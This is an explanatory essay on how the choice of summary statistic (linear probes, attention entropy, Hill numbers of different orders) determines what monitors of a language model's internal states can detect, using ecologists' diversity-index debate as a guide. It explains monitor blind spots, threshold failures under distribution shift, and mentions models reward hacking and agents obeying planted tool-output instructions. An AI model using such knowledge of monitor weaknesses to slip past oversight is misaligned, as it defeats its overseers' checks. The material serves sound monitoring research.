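# How the choice of summary statistic shapes what monitors of AI internal states can detect

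## What a monitor of internal states reads, and why it must summarise

A monitor of internal states computes a score from the numbers a language model produces while it processes text, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers use such monitors to look for harmful requests, wrong answers, cheating on tests and similar events. The model produces hundreds of millions of these numbers for a page or two of text, while an alarm is a yes or a no, so every monitor needs a rule for reducing them, called a summary statistic. Two monitors that read the same model on the same text can disagree because their builders chose different statistics, often by habit.

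### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using both the vector itself and information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, which many papers call an activation. Because the layers mix in context, the hidden state for "shot" differs between a text about vaccines and a text about basketball.

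Each layer has several attention heads, which mix information across tokens. For each token, a head computes a relevance score for every visible token, which in a text-generating model means the token itself and everything before it. The softmax function converts these scores into non-negative weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention distribution at that token, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of information from the visible tokens. Nearly all the information comes from one earlier token if its weight is 0.97, while equal weights give a plain average.

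Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, illustrates how much data a model's internal states contain. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each token therefore produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 hidden-state numbers, plus 1,024 attention distributions, one for each head. A text of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million hidden-state numbers and about 513 million attention weights. The number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because later tokens can attend to more tokens, and reaches about 2 billion at 2,000 tokens.

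### Trained probes and training-free statistics

One way to get a score out of all this is to learn it from examples. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from internal states. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual baseline: collect labelled texts, take the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression. For a single hidden state x, the probe computes

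score = σ(w · x + b),

where w is a vector of learned weights (4,096 of them for Llama-3.1-8B), b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score reflects how far the hidden state lies along it.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this general kind on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. The probes were meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as when someone asks for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets.

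The alternative needs no labels. The builder picks a formula in advance and also decides in advance whether a high value means trouble. HeadEntropy, which Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, predicts wrong answers from how widely attention heads spread their weights. For an attention distribution with weights p₁, p₂ and so on, it computes

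1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

which is zero when all the weight sits on one token and approaches one when the weight spreads evenly over many. HeadEntropy averages this value over the tokens in a section of text, such as the answer, and then over all heads. A high average counts as a sign that the answer is wrong.

The main attraction of both kinds is that they need little extra computation. A developer could instead have a second language model read every conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that this adds about 25% to the computation when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A linear probe adds little more than one dot product per token, because the main model already computes its hidden states to produce text. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.1% as an illustrative figure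 for the probe's extra computation, since the true figure depends on confidential details of the model. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that their probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

Probes are now in everyday use because they reduce computation by this much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This system adds roughly 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber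 misuse of Gemini.

Internal states can also yield information that a model's answers do not. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compares probes on five code-reviewing models with the models' own yes-or-no answers about the same code. The probes were right 72–77% of the time and the answers 49–52%, which is close to chance, although the probes were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes found cases of reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose) that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in that result.

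This advantage is limited because activations are a fixed function of the model's input, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. An ideal reader with the full input and unlimited computation could therefore do at least as well as any probe. A probe is useful because it needs little computation to get information that is otherwise hard to extract.

### From many numbers to one alarm

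The summary statistic is also a fixed function of the internal states, so it can lose information but never add any. Suppose an attention head has four visible tokens and gives them weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. On another text it gives them 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The squared weights sum to 0.52 in both cases, so the HeadEntropy formula returns 0.48 both times, and no threshold on that value can tell the two patterns apart. Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of spread, is the sum of −p ln p over the weights. It gives 0.94 for the first pattern and 0.67 for the second. If the event that matters to the builder turns the first pattern into the second, a monitor of this head can detect it using Shannon entropy but not using squared weights. The two formulas belong to one family, whose members differ in an exponent called the order. Ecologists have argued for more than fifty years over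 which order to use when they summarise the species in a habitat.

Choosing a formula is one of several steps in designing a monitor. The first is deciding whether to read hidden states or attention, and from which layers, heads and tokens. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, notes that Anthropic's probes read all layers while Google DeepMind's read a single middle layer.

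Next the builder has to reduce a distribution, a vector or a matrix to a number. For attention, that number is usually an entropy. For one hidden state, it is usually a dot product with a learned direction. The hidden states of a whole text form a matrix with one row per token, and the builder can also summarise its geometry, for example by counting how many directions the rows spread into.

The next step is normalisation, which rescales a value so that length, size or subject matter does not determine it. Shannon entropy over n visible tokens cannot exceed ln n, which is 2.3 for ten tokens and 6.9 for a thousand. Without a correction, a monitor may flag a prompt just because it is long.

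Pooling combines the values from many tokens, heads or layers into one. McKenzie and colleagues tried six ways of pooling over tokens, including the mean, the maximum and the value at the last token. Pooling can come before or after other steps, such as taking a dot product, and sometimes the order matters. Averaging the hidden states and then taking the dot product gives the same result as taking the dot product for each token and then averaging. With the maximum instead of the mean, the two orders generally give different results.

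The last choice is where to set the threshold. It is also the one that settles how often people get interrupted for nothing.

In practice, many builders try a range of combinations and keep the one that scores best. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* reports a sweep for each model over layers, four pooling rules and three strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the learned weights small). The sweep selected the combination with the highest AUROC in cross-validation, which tests on portions of the training data held back in turn. This routine is sensible, but it makes the choice of statistic depend on the metric used.

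### Error rates, thresholds and AUROC

In this example, a monitor scores four harmful prompts and five harmless ones, and raises an alarm for any score above 0.5. The top row of the table shows the data the builder used to set that threshold.

| Data | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.85 |
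| New | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.85 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here one in five. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that don't set one off, here one in four. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At a threshold of 0.75, there are no false alarms, but the monitor misses half of the harmful prompts.

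AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the scores without any threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. Four harmful and five harmless prompts make twenty pairs. The harmful prompt has the higher score in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the score points the wrong way.

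The bottom row of the table shows a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it runs on. Every score has halved, which could happen if the monitor averages over tokens and the new prompts are twice as long, with half the text being filler that scores zero. The monitor now detects nothing, even though the AUROC is the same because the ranking has not changed.

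Even without a shift, a monitor with a high AUROC can fail at the threshold an operator needs. If six of 100 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 94 score below every harmful prompt, the AUROC is 0.94. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless prompts has to set the threshold among the top six scores, where the monitor catches no harmful prompts.

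In one of Gao's tests, a monitor predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in ten attempts. That is a small sample, just under the 40 cases Gao had required in advance, but catching none of them is hard to explain by chance. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose as their best had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. When they allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%.

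For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues use a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so that the low rates count for more. Even a low false positive rate can mislead if it is measured per check rather than per task. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes about 40% per task when a harmless task goes through ten independent checks.

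### Sensitivity, robustness and interpretability

AUROC is therefore too narrow a basis for choosing a statistic. Each step in the chain affects three qualities of the monitor, and a choice that improves one can worsen another.

Sensitivity describes which events change the score. Shannon entropy distinguishes the two attention patterns above, but the squared-weight formula does not. A statistic can also respond to the wrong things. Taking the maximum over tokens makes one harmful sentence stand out in a long document, but also one odd, harmless token.

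A monitor is robust if it still performs well on new data. Gao's thresholds, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. Training on labels tends to improve accuracy on familiar data but does not always improve robustness. Across five models and five datasets, the HeadEntropy average had a mean AUROC of 0.736 without training, while a trained hidden-state probe reached 0.739 when Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on subject matter it had not trained on.

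Interpretability, finally, concerns what one can conclude from an alarm. A HeadEntropy alarm means only that attention was widely spread. Inferring that the answer is wrong relies on a correlation that Ostmeier and colleagues measured on question-answering and similar tests, and it may be weaker elsewhere. A probe's alarm means that the hidden states resemble those of the positive training examples, which may share features the builder did not intend. In the first training conversations that GPT-4o wrote for McKenzie and colleagues, particular words revealed the label. The researchers had to filter out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by terms such as "minor" or "trivial", since a probe might otherwise have learned little more than the vocabulary.

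Gao proposes a ladder of claims for activation monitors. Good ranking on held-out data shows only that a probe can extract the information from the activations. To claim predictive value, the builder must also show that the probe adds something to a competitive monitor that sees only the visible text. To call the score a valid alarm, the builder needs a threshold fixed in advance on independent data, enough positive cases to test it, and evidence that the false-alarm rate holds in the new setting. Gao audited monitors in four settings, and none met the requirements for a valid alarm.

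## Hill numbers: one formula for richness, Shannon and Simpson

Shannon entropy and HeadEntropy's squared-weight formula both measure how evenly a total divides into shares. Ecologists do the same when they measure the diversity of a community, where each share is the fraction of animals that belong to one species. Three common measures are the number of species, Shannon entropy, and an index based on squared shares that Edward Simpson introduced in 1949. Hill (1973) showed in *Diversity and Evenness* that all three belong to one continuous family, whose members differ only in how much weight they give to rarer species.

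In a hypothetical community A, one species makes up half of the animals and fifty others make up 1% each. A second hypothetical community, B, has eight species with equal shares of 12.5%. A has many more species, but two animals picked at random in A belong to the same species 25.5% of the time, about twice as often as in B. Which community counts as more diverse therefore depends on which Hill number one uses.

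### The formula and its special cases

Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), derives the family by looking for an equivalent community in which all species are equally common. Choose a number q, called the order, raise each share to the power q, and add up the results. If there are D equally common species, each has a share of 1/D, and the sum is D × (1/D)^q = D^(1−q). Setting this equal to the sum for the real community and solving for D gives

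D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the species present. This is the Hill number of order q. It is an effective number of species: a community with D_q = 8 is as diverse, at that order, as one with eight equally common species. For B, the answer is 8 at every order.

At q = 0, every share turns into 1, so D₀ is the number of species, or species richness. At q = 2, the formula becomes 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), the inverse Simpson index. The sum of squares is the chance that two randomly drawn animals belong to the same species. One minus that sum is the Gini–Simpson index, which HeadEntropy computes from attention weights.

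At q = 1 the formula has no value, because the exponent would be 1/0, but it does have a limit. Taking logarithms gives

ln D_q = ln(p₁^q + p₂^q + …) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, the numerator and denominator of ln D_q = ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q) both approach zero, so we can use L'Hôpital's rule to find the limit. At q = 1, the derivative of the numerator with respect to q is Σ p ln p, and the derivative of the denominator is −1. The limit is therefore −Σ p ln p, which is Shannon entropy, and D₁ is its exponential.

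As q grows towards infinity, the largest share dominates the sum, and D_q approaches 1 divided by that share. *Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020) calls this limit the Berger–Parker index, though some ecologists use the name for the largest share itself.

| Order | Usual index | Index for A | Index for B | Conversion of index x | D_q for A | D_q for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Species richness | 51 | 8 | x | 51 | 8 |
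| 1 | Shannon entropy | 2.65 | 2.08 | exp(x) | 14.1 | 8 |
| 2 | Gini–Simpson index | 0.745 | 0.875 | 1/(1 − x) | 3.9 | 8 |
| ∞ | Largest share | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1/x | 2 | 8 |

A is more diverse at orders 0 and 1, and B is more diverse at orders 2 and infinity. Shannon and Simpson therefore rank the two communities differently.

Several other indices use the same sum. The logarithm of D_q is the Rényi entropy of order q, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. Physicists often use the Tsallis entropy, (1 − (p₁^q + p₂^q + …))/(q − 1), which equals the Gini–Simpson index at order 2. Jost shows that all such indices with the same q give the same effective number. The Rényi and Tsallis entropies of order 2 therefore always rank two communities the same way, but changing the order can change the ranking.

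### Why effective numbers are easier to read

Most people would agree that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight. Jost points out that their Shannon entropies, with logarithms to base 2, are 4 and 3. Their Hill numbers are 16 and 8. Hill numbers also have what Jost calls the doubling property. If an ecologist splits every species into two equal groups, such as males and females, and counts each group as a species, the Hill number of any order doubles.

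Leinster's lecture *Measuring diversity* shows how badly percentage changes in raw entropy can mislead. If an asteroid kills 90% of the million equally common species on a continent, Shannon entropy falls from ln 1,000,000 to ln 100,000, a loss of 17%. If a bird eats one of four equally common insect species on a patch of grass, entropy falls from ln 4 to ln 3, a larger loss of 21%. The effective number of species falls by 90% in the first case and by 25% in the second.

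The Gini–Simpson index has a worse problem, because it can never exceed 1. It is 0.875 for eight equally common species, 0.98 for fifty and 0.99 for a hundred, so large differences among diverse communities barely show. Jost illustrates this with other researchers' counts of butterflies in the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer as in the other. Yet the average Gini–Simpson index within a layer was 95% of the index for both layers combined, which suggests two nearly identical communities. After conversion to effective numbers, the figure was 59%, close to the 50% expected for two equally weighted communities with no species in common.

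Converting a diversity index to an effective number preserves the ranking of single distributions but can change the ranking of averages. Suppose two attention heads spread their weights over 1 and 16 effective tokens on one text, and over 2 effective tokens each on another. The mean Gini–Simpson index is 0.47 for the first text and 0.50 for the second, but the mean effective number is 8.5 for the first and 2 for the second, which reverses the ranking. Jost advises averaging the entropies (here, the Gini–Simpson indices) before converting, much as a statistician works with variances and then takes a square root. This gives effective numbers of 1.9 and 2, which preserves the ranking by mean Gini–Simpson index.

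### Hill numbers as averages of rarity

The formula also has a reading in terms of rarity. Define the rarity of a species as 1/p, so that a species with a 1% share has a rarity of 100. A power mean of order t takes values x₁, x₂ and so on, raises each to the power t, averages the results with weights p₁, p₂ and so on, and then reverses the power:

M_t = (p₁x₁^t + p₂x₂^t + …)^(1/t).

If each x is a rarity 1/p and t is 1 − q, each term becomes p × p^(q−1) = p^q, and the power mean equals D_q. So a Hill number is the average rarity of the animals in a community, and the order q determines the kind of average.

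In community A, half of the animals have a rarity of 2 and the other half have a rarity of 100. All the values in the table for A follow from these two numbers:

- q = 0 (t = 1) gives the arithmetic mean, (2 + 100)/2 = 51.
- q = 1 (t = 0, again as a limit) gives the geometric mean, √(2 × 100) = 14.1.
- q = 2 (t = −1) gives the harmonic mean, 2/(1/2 + 1/100) = 3.9.
- q = ∞ (t = −∞) gives the minimum, 2.

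Jost describes orders below 1 as favouring rare species and orders above 1 as favouring common ones, with q = 1 weighing each species by its frequency. The developers of MeanRarity, a software package for computing Hill numbers, find it simpler to say that every order weighs species by frequency, and that changing the order only stretches or compresses the scale used to measure rarity. Both descriptions use the same arithmetic. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) call the resulting sensitivity to rare or common species "leverage", and write that the researcher has to choose it.

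The family of power means continues beyond the arithmetic mean, which is the case t = 1. For the rarities in A, M_t is 51 at t = 1, 70.7 at t = 2 and 93.3 at t = 10, and it approaches the maximum, 100, as t goes to infinity. To see why, let x₁ be the largest value and p₁ its weight. The power mean is at most x₁ and at least p₁^(1/t) × x₁, which is what remains after dropping all the other terms. As t grows, p₁^(1/t) approaches 1, so the lower bound approaches x₁. The average and the maximum, two common ways of pooling token scores, therefore belong to the same family.

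For diversity, values of t above 1 correspond to negative orders, which ecologists generally avoid. At q = −1, A would have 70.7 effective species, more than the 51 that live there. Leinster objects that at negative orders an even distribution no longer has the highest diversity, which conflicts with what most people mean by "diversity".

### How much a rare species counts

The order controls how strongly a Hill number responds to small shares. A species with share p adds p^q to the sum, and the derivative of p^q with respect to p is

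q p^(q−1).

When q is between 0 and 1, the exponent q − 1 is negative, so the derivative grows without limit as p approaches zero. At q = 0.5, it is 5 for a share of 0.01 and 50 for a share of 0.0001. When q is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the derivative shrinks to zero as p does. At q = 2, it is 0.02 for a share of 0.01 and 0.0002 for a share of 0.0001.

The derivative of p^q does not properly describe the cases q = 0 and q = 1. At q = 0, p^q equals 1 for any positive share, so its derivative is zero, but a species' contribution jumps from 0 to 1 when its first member arrives. D₀ therefore stays the same when shares shift among species that remain present, and rises by 1 when a single member of a new species arrives. At q = 1, p^q is just p and the sum is 1 for every community, so the relevant term is −p ln p, from Shannon entropy. Its derivative, −ln p − 1, also grows without limit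 as p approaches zero, but slowly, from 3.6 at a share of 0.01 to 8.2 at a share of 0.0001.

These derivatives treat one share in isolation, but in a real community one share can grow only if others shrink. Suppose a ninth species with a share of 0.001 joins community B, and the other eight shares shrink in proportion. D₀ rises from 8 to 9, or 12.5%. The Hill number of order 0.5 rises by 2.1%, D₁ by 0.6% and D₂ by 0.2%. The rise in D₂ comes from the smaller shares of the original eight species, since the new species adds only 0.000001 to the sum of squared shares, which is about 0.125.

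### Diversity profiles

A diversity profile is the graph of D_q against q. It never rises, because t falls as q rises, and a power mean never rises as t falls. The profile is flat if all the species present are equally common, as in B, and otherwise it falls throughout. The profile of A starts at 51, falls to 32.6 at q = 0.5, 14.1 at q = 1 and 6.1 at q = 1.5, then levels off towards 2. It crosses B's profile, which is flat at 8, near q = 1.3.

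The shape of a profile shows things that no single Hill number can. In Leinster's example, there are eight species of great ape, and humans make up 99.99% of the individuals. D₀ is 8, but the profile drops almost immediately to just above 1, which means that seven of the species are extremely rare compared with the eighth.

If two profiles do not cross, one community is at least as diverse as the other at every order q, so the choice of q cannot change the ranking. If they do cross, they do not determine which community is more diverse (Grabchak et al., 2017, *The Generalized Simpson's Entropy is a Measure of Biodiversity*). Crossings are common in practice. In published data on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, Leinster found that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, consider the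 choice of order in such cases a value judgement.

Leinster proves that two communities with the same complete profile must have the same list of shares, possibly in a different order. The profile therefore omits only which species has which share, but that information can be important. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. They extend the formula to include a similarity score for each pair of species.

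### The same example as attention

The formula applies to shares of attention as well as shares of animals. Suppose attention head A has 51 visible tokens and places half of its weight on one token and 1% on each of the other fifty. Head B divides its weight equally among eight tokens. Shannon entropy gives 14.1 effective tokens for A and 8 for B, while squared weights give 3.9 for A and 8 for B. A monitor that treats widely spread attention as a warning sign would therefore rank A as more suspicious using Shannon entropy, but B as more suspicious using squared weights.

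The disagreement appears even without an entropy formula. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, sorted the tokens of a model's answers by the Shannon entropy of their attention and counted how many positions it takes to accumulate a fixed fraction of the attention weight. Tokens with low entropy needed fewer positions. Whether A or B needs fewer positions depends on the fraction. Half of the weight takes one position in A and four in B, while 90% takes 41 in A and eight in B.

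*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) reports both orders, using the mean sum of squared weights and Shannon entropy as complementary measures of how concentrated attention is. The two measures would rank A and B in opposite orders by concentration.

Distributions with one dominant token, like A, also occur in real models. Many attention heads place much of their weight on the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 for LLaMA-8B with the first token included and 2.61 with it excluded. If the logarithms are natural, these averages correspond to about 3.4 and 13.6 effective tokens, so a single dominant token can make the effective number low even when the rest of the attention is spread widely.

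Order 0 is of little use for attention. The softmax function gives every visible token a positive weight, so D₀ counts all the visible tokens except any whose weight rounds to zero. If head B also had 43 other visible tokens with a weight of one millionth each, D₀ would rise from 8 to 51, while D₁ would rise only to 8.004.

The higher orders can miss changes among the smaller weights. Suppose head A keeps half of its weight on the same token but moves the other half from fifty tokens onto five, with 10% on each. D₁ falls from 14.1 to 4.5, a drop of 68%. D₂ falls from 3.9 to 3.3, a drop of 15%, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between texts. D∞ stays at 2, so a monitor that uses only the largest weight cannot detect the change.

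## What ecologists concluded about choosing the order

Community A has one dominant species, while community B has eight equally common ones. A is more diverse than B at order 1 but less diverse at order 2. Anyone comparing them must choose an order, report several, or reject the question of which is more diverse. Ecologists have defended each of these responses since the early 1970s. They now largely agree on the mathematics, but disagree about which scale to use, whether to treat all species as equally different, and whether evidence can settle the choice of order.

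### Hurlbert's case against a single ranking

Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, rejected the question of which index correctly measures diversity. A community has many statistical properties, which can rank the same communities differently. An index that combines the number of species with their evenness has to weigh one against the other, and nobody can find the correct weights without an agreed definition of diversity. Hurlbert was especially critical of Shannon entropy, which ecologists had borrowed from information theory, because nobody had explained what bits per individual meant for the individuals in a community.

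Hurlbert recommended measuring properties with a direct biological meaning instead. One is the chance that two individuals who meet belong to different species. In a community of N individuals, this is

N/(N − 1) × (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)),

which is the Gini–Simpson index with a small correction, because an animal cannot meet itself. The number matters to an insect that can eat only one kind of plant, since a high value means that most of the plants it comes across will usually be the wrong kind.

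Another such property is the expected number of species among n random individuals. In a large community, it is

E(S_n) = (1 − (1 − p₁)^n) + (1 − (1 − p₂)^n) + …,

where each term is the chance that at least one of the n individuals belongs to that species. Here n can stand for something concrete, such as the number of animals a predator encounters in a day. A predator that encounters ten animals meets 5.8 species on average in A and 5.9 in B. One that encounters a hundred meets 32.7 species in A and 8.0 in B. Which community offers more variety therefore depends on how far the predator ranges.

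The encounter probability corresponds to the Hill number of order 2, and Leinster and Cobbold prove that the expected number of species among m individuals is a combination of the Hill numbers of orders 2 to m. Hurlbert adds a reason for preferring one measure over another.

Hurlbert also distinguished abundance from importance. The fungus that causes chestnut blight accounts for very little of the productivity of forests in the eastern United States, yet it has a major influence on them. An index computed only from shares cannot reflect that influence, whatever its order.

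Finally, Hurlbert warned that a correlation between an index and some other property of a community does not show that the index is appropriate or useful. The warning applies to monitors too, because builders usually choose a statistic by how well it predicts a label.

### Effective numbers and a dissent

In 1973, Hill placed the common diversity indices in one continuous family. Hurlbert had been troubled that the indices conflict, but Leinster and Cobbold conclude that this conflict means only that diversity profiles can cross. Their conclusion is a good answer to the charge that diversity is meaningless, but it does not settle which order to use.

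Jost traced the confusion to a habit of treating indices as if they were diversities. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, but an engineer who uses the radius in place of the volume will get dangerously wrong answers. Jost proposed converting indices to effective numbers.

Jost also gave order 1 a special status because it weights each species by its frequency. This is a reason to use order 1 only if you want that weighting, and a conservationist who values every species equally would want order 0.

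According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (2016), a forum of ecologists reached a surprising consensus in favour of Hill numbers after decades of intense debate. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, object that many papers now present Hill numbers as the best choice for every question. Their objection concerns what happens when an ecologist adds one more species to a community in which all species are equally common:

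| Measure | Increase from 5 to 6 species | Increase from 500 to 501 species |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number of any order | 1 | 1 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.03 | 0.000004 |

Ricotta and Feoli accept that, for conservation, a hundred species should count as twice as diverse as fifty. But a sixth species may change a community's stability, or its response to a disturbance, far more than a 501st would. For questions about these effects, they prefer a measure that levels off as species are added.

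Jost treats this levelling off as a defect, but Hurlbert had inferred from it that once a community has a moderate number of species, even a large increase may change little for an individual living in it. Jost's conclusion is compatible with this view, since he accepts that raw indices have properties that suit them to specific uses.

This dispute is about scale, not order. Scale matters when someone averages the values, subtracts one from another, or fits a straight line to them, but not when they only rank two communities.

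### Profiles and similar species

Leinster and Cobbold avoid choosing an order by drawing the whole profile. In one example, they use another team's surveys of a coral reef off Roatán, an island in the Caribbean. The surveyors found three fewer coral species in 2005 than in 1996, so diversity fell at order 0. The profiles for the two years cross at an order of about 0.3, and from order 1 upwards the reef gained two to three effective species. The crossing shows that the reef lost some species while the remaining ones became more evenly distributed, whereas a single index would have shown only a gain or only a loss.

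Drawing a profile takes little work, because diversity usually falls steeply between orders 0 and 1 and levels off soon after order 2. Leinster and Cobbold say the values at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually give a good idea of the whole curve. But a manager who can protect only one of two sites still has to choose between them when their profiles cross, and a monitor still has to either raise an alarm or not.

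Leinster and Cobbold's extended formula also takes account of how alike the species are, using a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair. The "ordinariness" of a species, written z, is the sum of all the shares in the community, each multiplied by that species' similarity to the one in question. The diversity of order q is then

D_q = (p₁z₁^(q−1) + p₂z₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1−q)).

If no two species have anything in common, z equals p and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number.

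Accounting for similarity between species helps when biologists revise a classification. Suppose three species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and new genetic evidence splits the third into two species with shares of 0.3 each. The ordinary Hill number of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although the animals are the same. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, each has an ordinariness of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, and the similarity-sensitive diversity rises only to 1/0.57 = 1.75.

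Accounting for similarity between species can also reverse a comparison of diversity. In a survey of one butterfly subfamily in the Ecuadorian rainforest, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order when Leinster and Cobbold treated all species as unrelated. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse at orders above about 1. Most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but they argue that a similarity of zero is also an assumption, and an extreme one.

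### The order as a value judgement

In *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) argue that no measure of diversity can be independent of how common each species is, though some ecologists have hoped to find one. Relative abundance affects every estimate, even a count of species, because rare species are easier to miss. Researchers therefore have to choose how much influence to give rare species.

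Newman and Peres-Neto go further and deny that this choice is scientific. In their example, a biologist has to recommend which of two sites to open to development. One site has more species and the other has a more even distribution, so which one counts as more diverse depends on q. More measurements would not settle the question, because the biologist has to decide what is worth protecting. Governments face the same problem under the 2022 Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Its goal is to stop the loss of areas of "high biodiversity importance", but according to the framework, such areas have no single definition. Newman and Peres-Neto compare diversity to fairness, which reasonable people also continue to disagree about even when they have the same facts.

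Newman and Peres-Neto show how an index builds in a judgement by considering a site where one species has a 70% share and nine others have about 3.3% each. In Shannon entropy, the dominant species contributes 0.25 and each rare one 0.11. In the sum of squares, the contributions are 0.49 and 0.0011. They infer that a conservationist who uses Simpson's index gives priority to dominant species. This does not quite follow, because a larger sum of squares means less diversity. A manager who wanted to maximise D₂ would try to reduce the dominant species' share. The example does show that rare species hardly affect the result at order 2.

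The argument is most convincing when people want to protect diversity itself. If ecologists instead use diversity to predict something else, such as how much pollen bees carry, they can test which order predicts it best.

### Testing orders against an outcome

Roswell, Harrison and Genung (2022), in *Biodiversity-ecosystem function relationships change in sign and magnitude*, ran such a test on 39 datasets, each covering many sites. Three datasets recorded how much pollen wild bees delivered to flowers, 32 recorded the biomass of reef fish, and four recorded the above-ground biomass of tropical trees. The researchers calculated Hill numbers for every site and correlated their logarithms with the logarithm of the total pollen or biomass. Their formula uses an exponent ℓ, equal to 1 − q, which they varied from −10 to 10, so the order q ran from 11 down to −9.

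At order 0, nearly all of the correlations were positive. The mean R², the share of the variation between sites that a straight line accounts for, was 0.381 at order 0 and 0.445 near order −0.5, which gives rare species more weight than a species count does. At orders 1 and 2, the mean correlation did not differ significantly from zero, and individual datasets showed both positive and negative correlations. The bee correlations were positive at every order, but in two of the tree datasets the strongest correlation was negative and occurred near order 1 or 2.

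The weak average relationship at orders 1 and 2 seems to come from two opposing effects. In all these datasets, the total is the number of individuals multiplied by their average contribution. Sites with high diversity at these orders tended to have larger contributions per individual but fewer individuals. A statistic can therefore look unrelated to an outcome even when it is clearly related to both of the outcome's components.

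The good results at negative orders need caution for a different reason. Roswell and colleagues warn that Hill numbers below about order −1 largely track total abundance, because as q becomes very negative, the Hill number approaches the rarity of the rarest species. If a species appears only once among N animals, its share is 1/N and its rarity is N, so the Hill number approaches the number of animals counted. In 11 of the 39 datasets, the strongest correlation was at an order below −4.

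A larger study found the same pattern. Yan, Morais and Bellwood (2025), in *Species abundances surpass richness effects in the biodiversity-ecosystem function relationship*, combined growth data for 1,480 fish species with 2,957 reef surveys to estimate how much new biomass the fish produce each day. They modelled this production using Hill numbers of four orders.

| Order | Usual name | Result in the 39 datasets (Roswell and colleagues) | Estimated effect on fish production (Yan and colleagues) |
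|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Inverse Simpson | No significant mean correlation | −0.11 |
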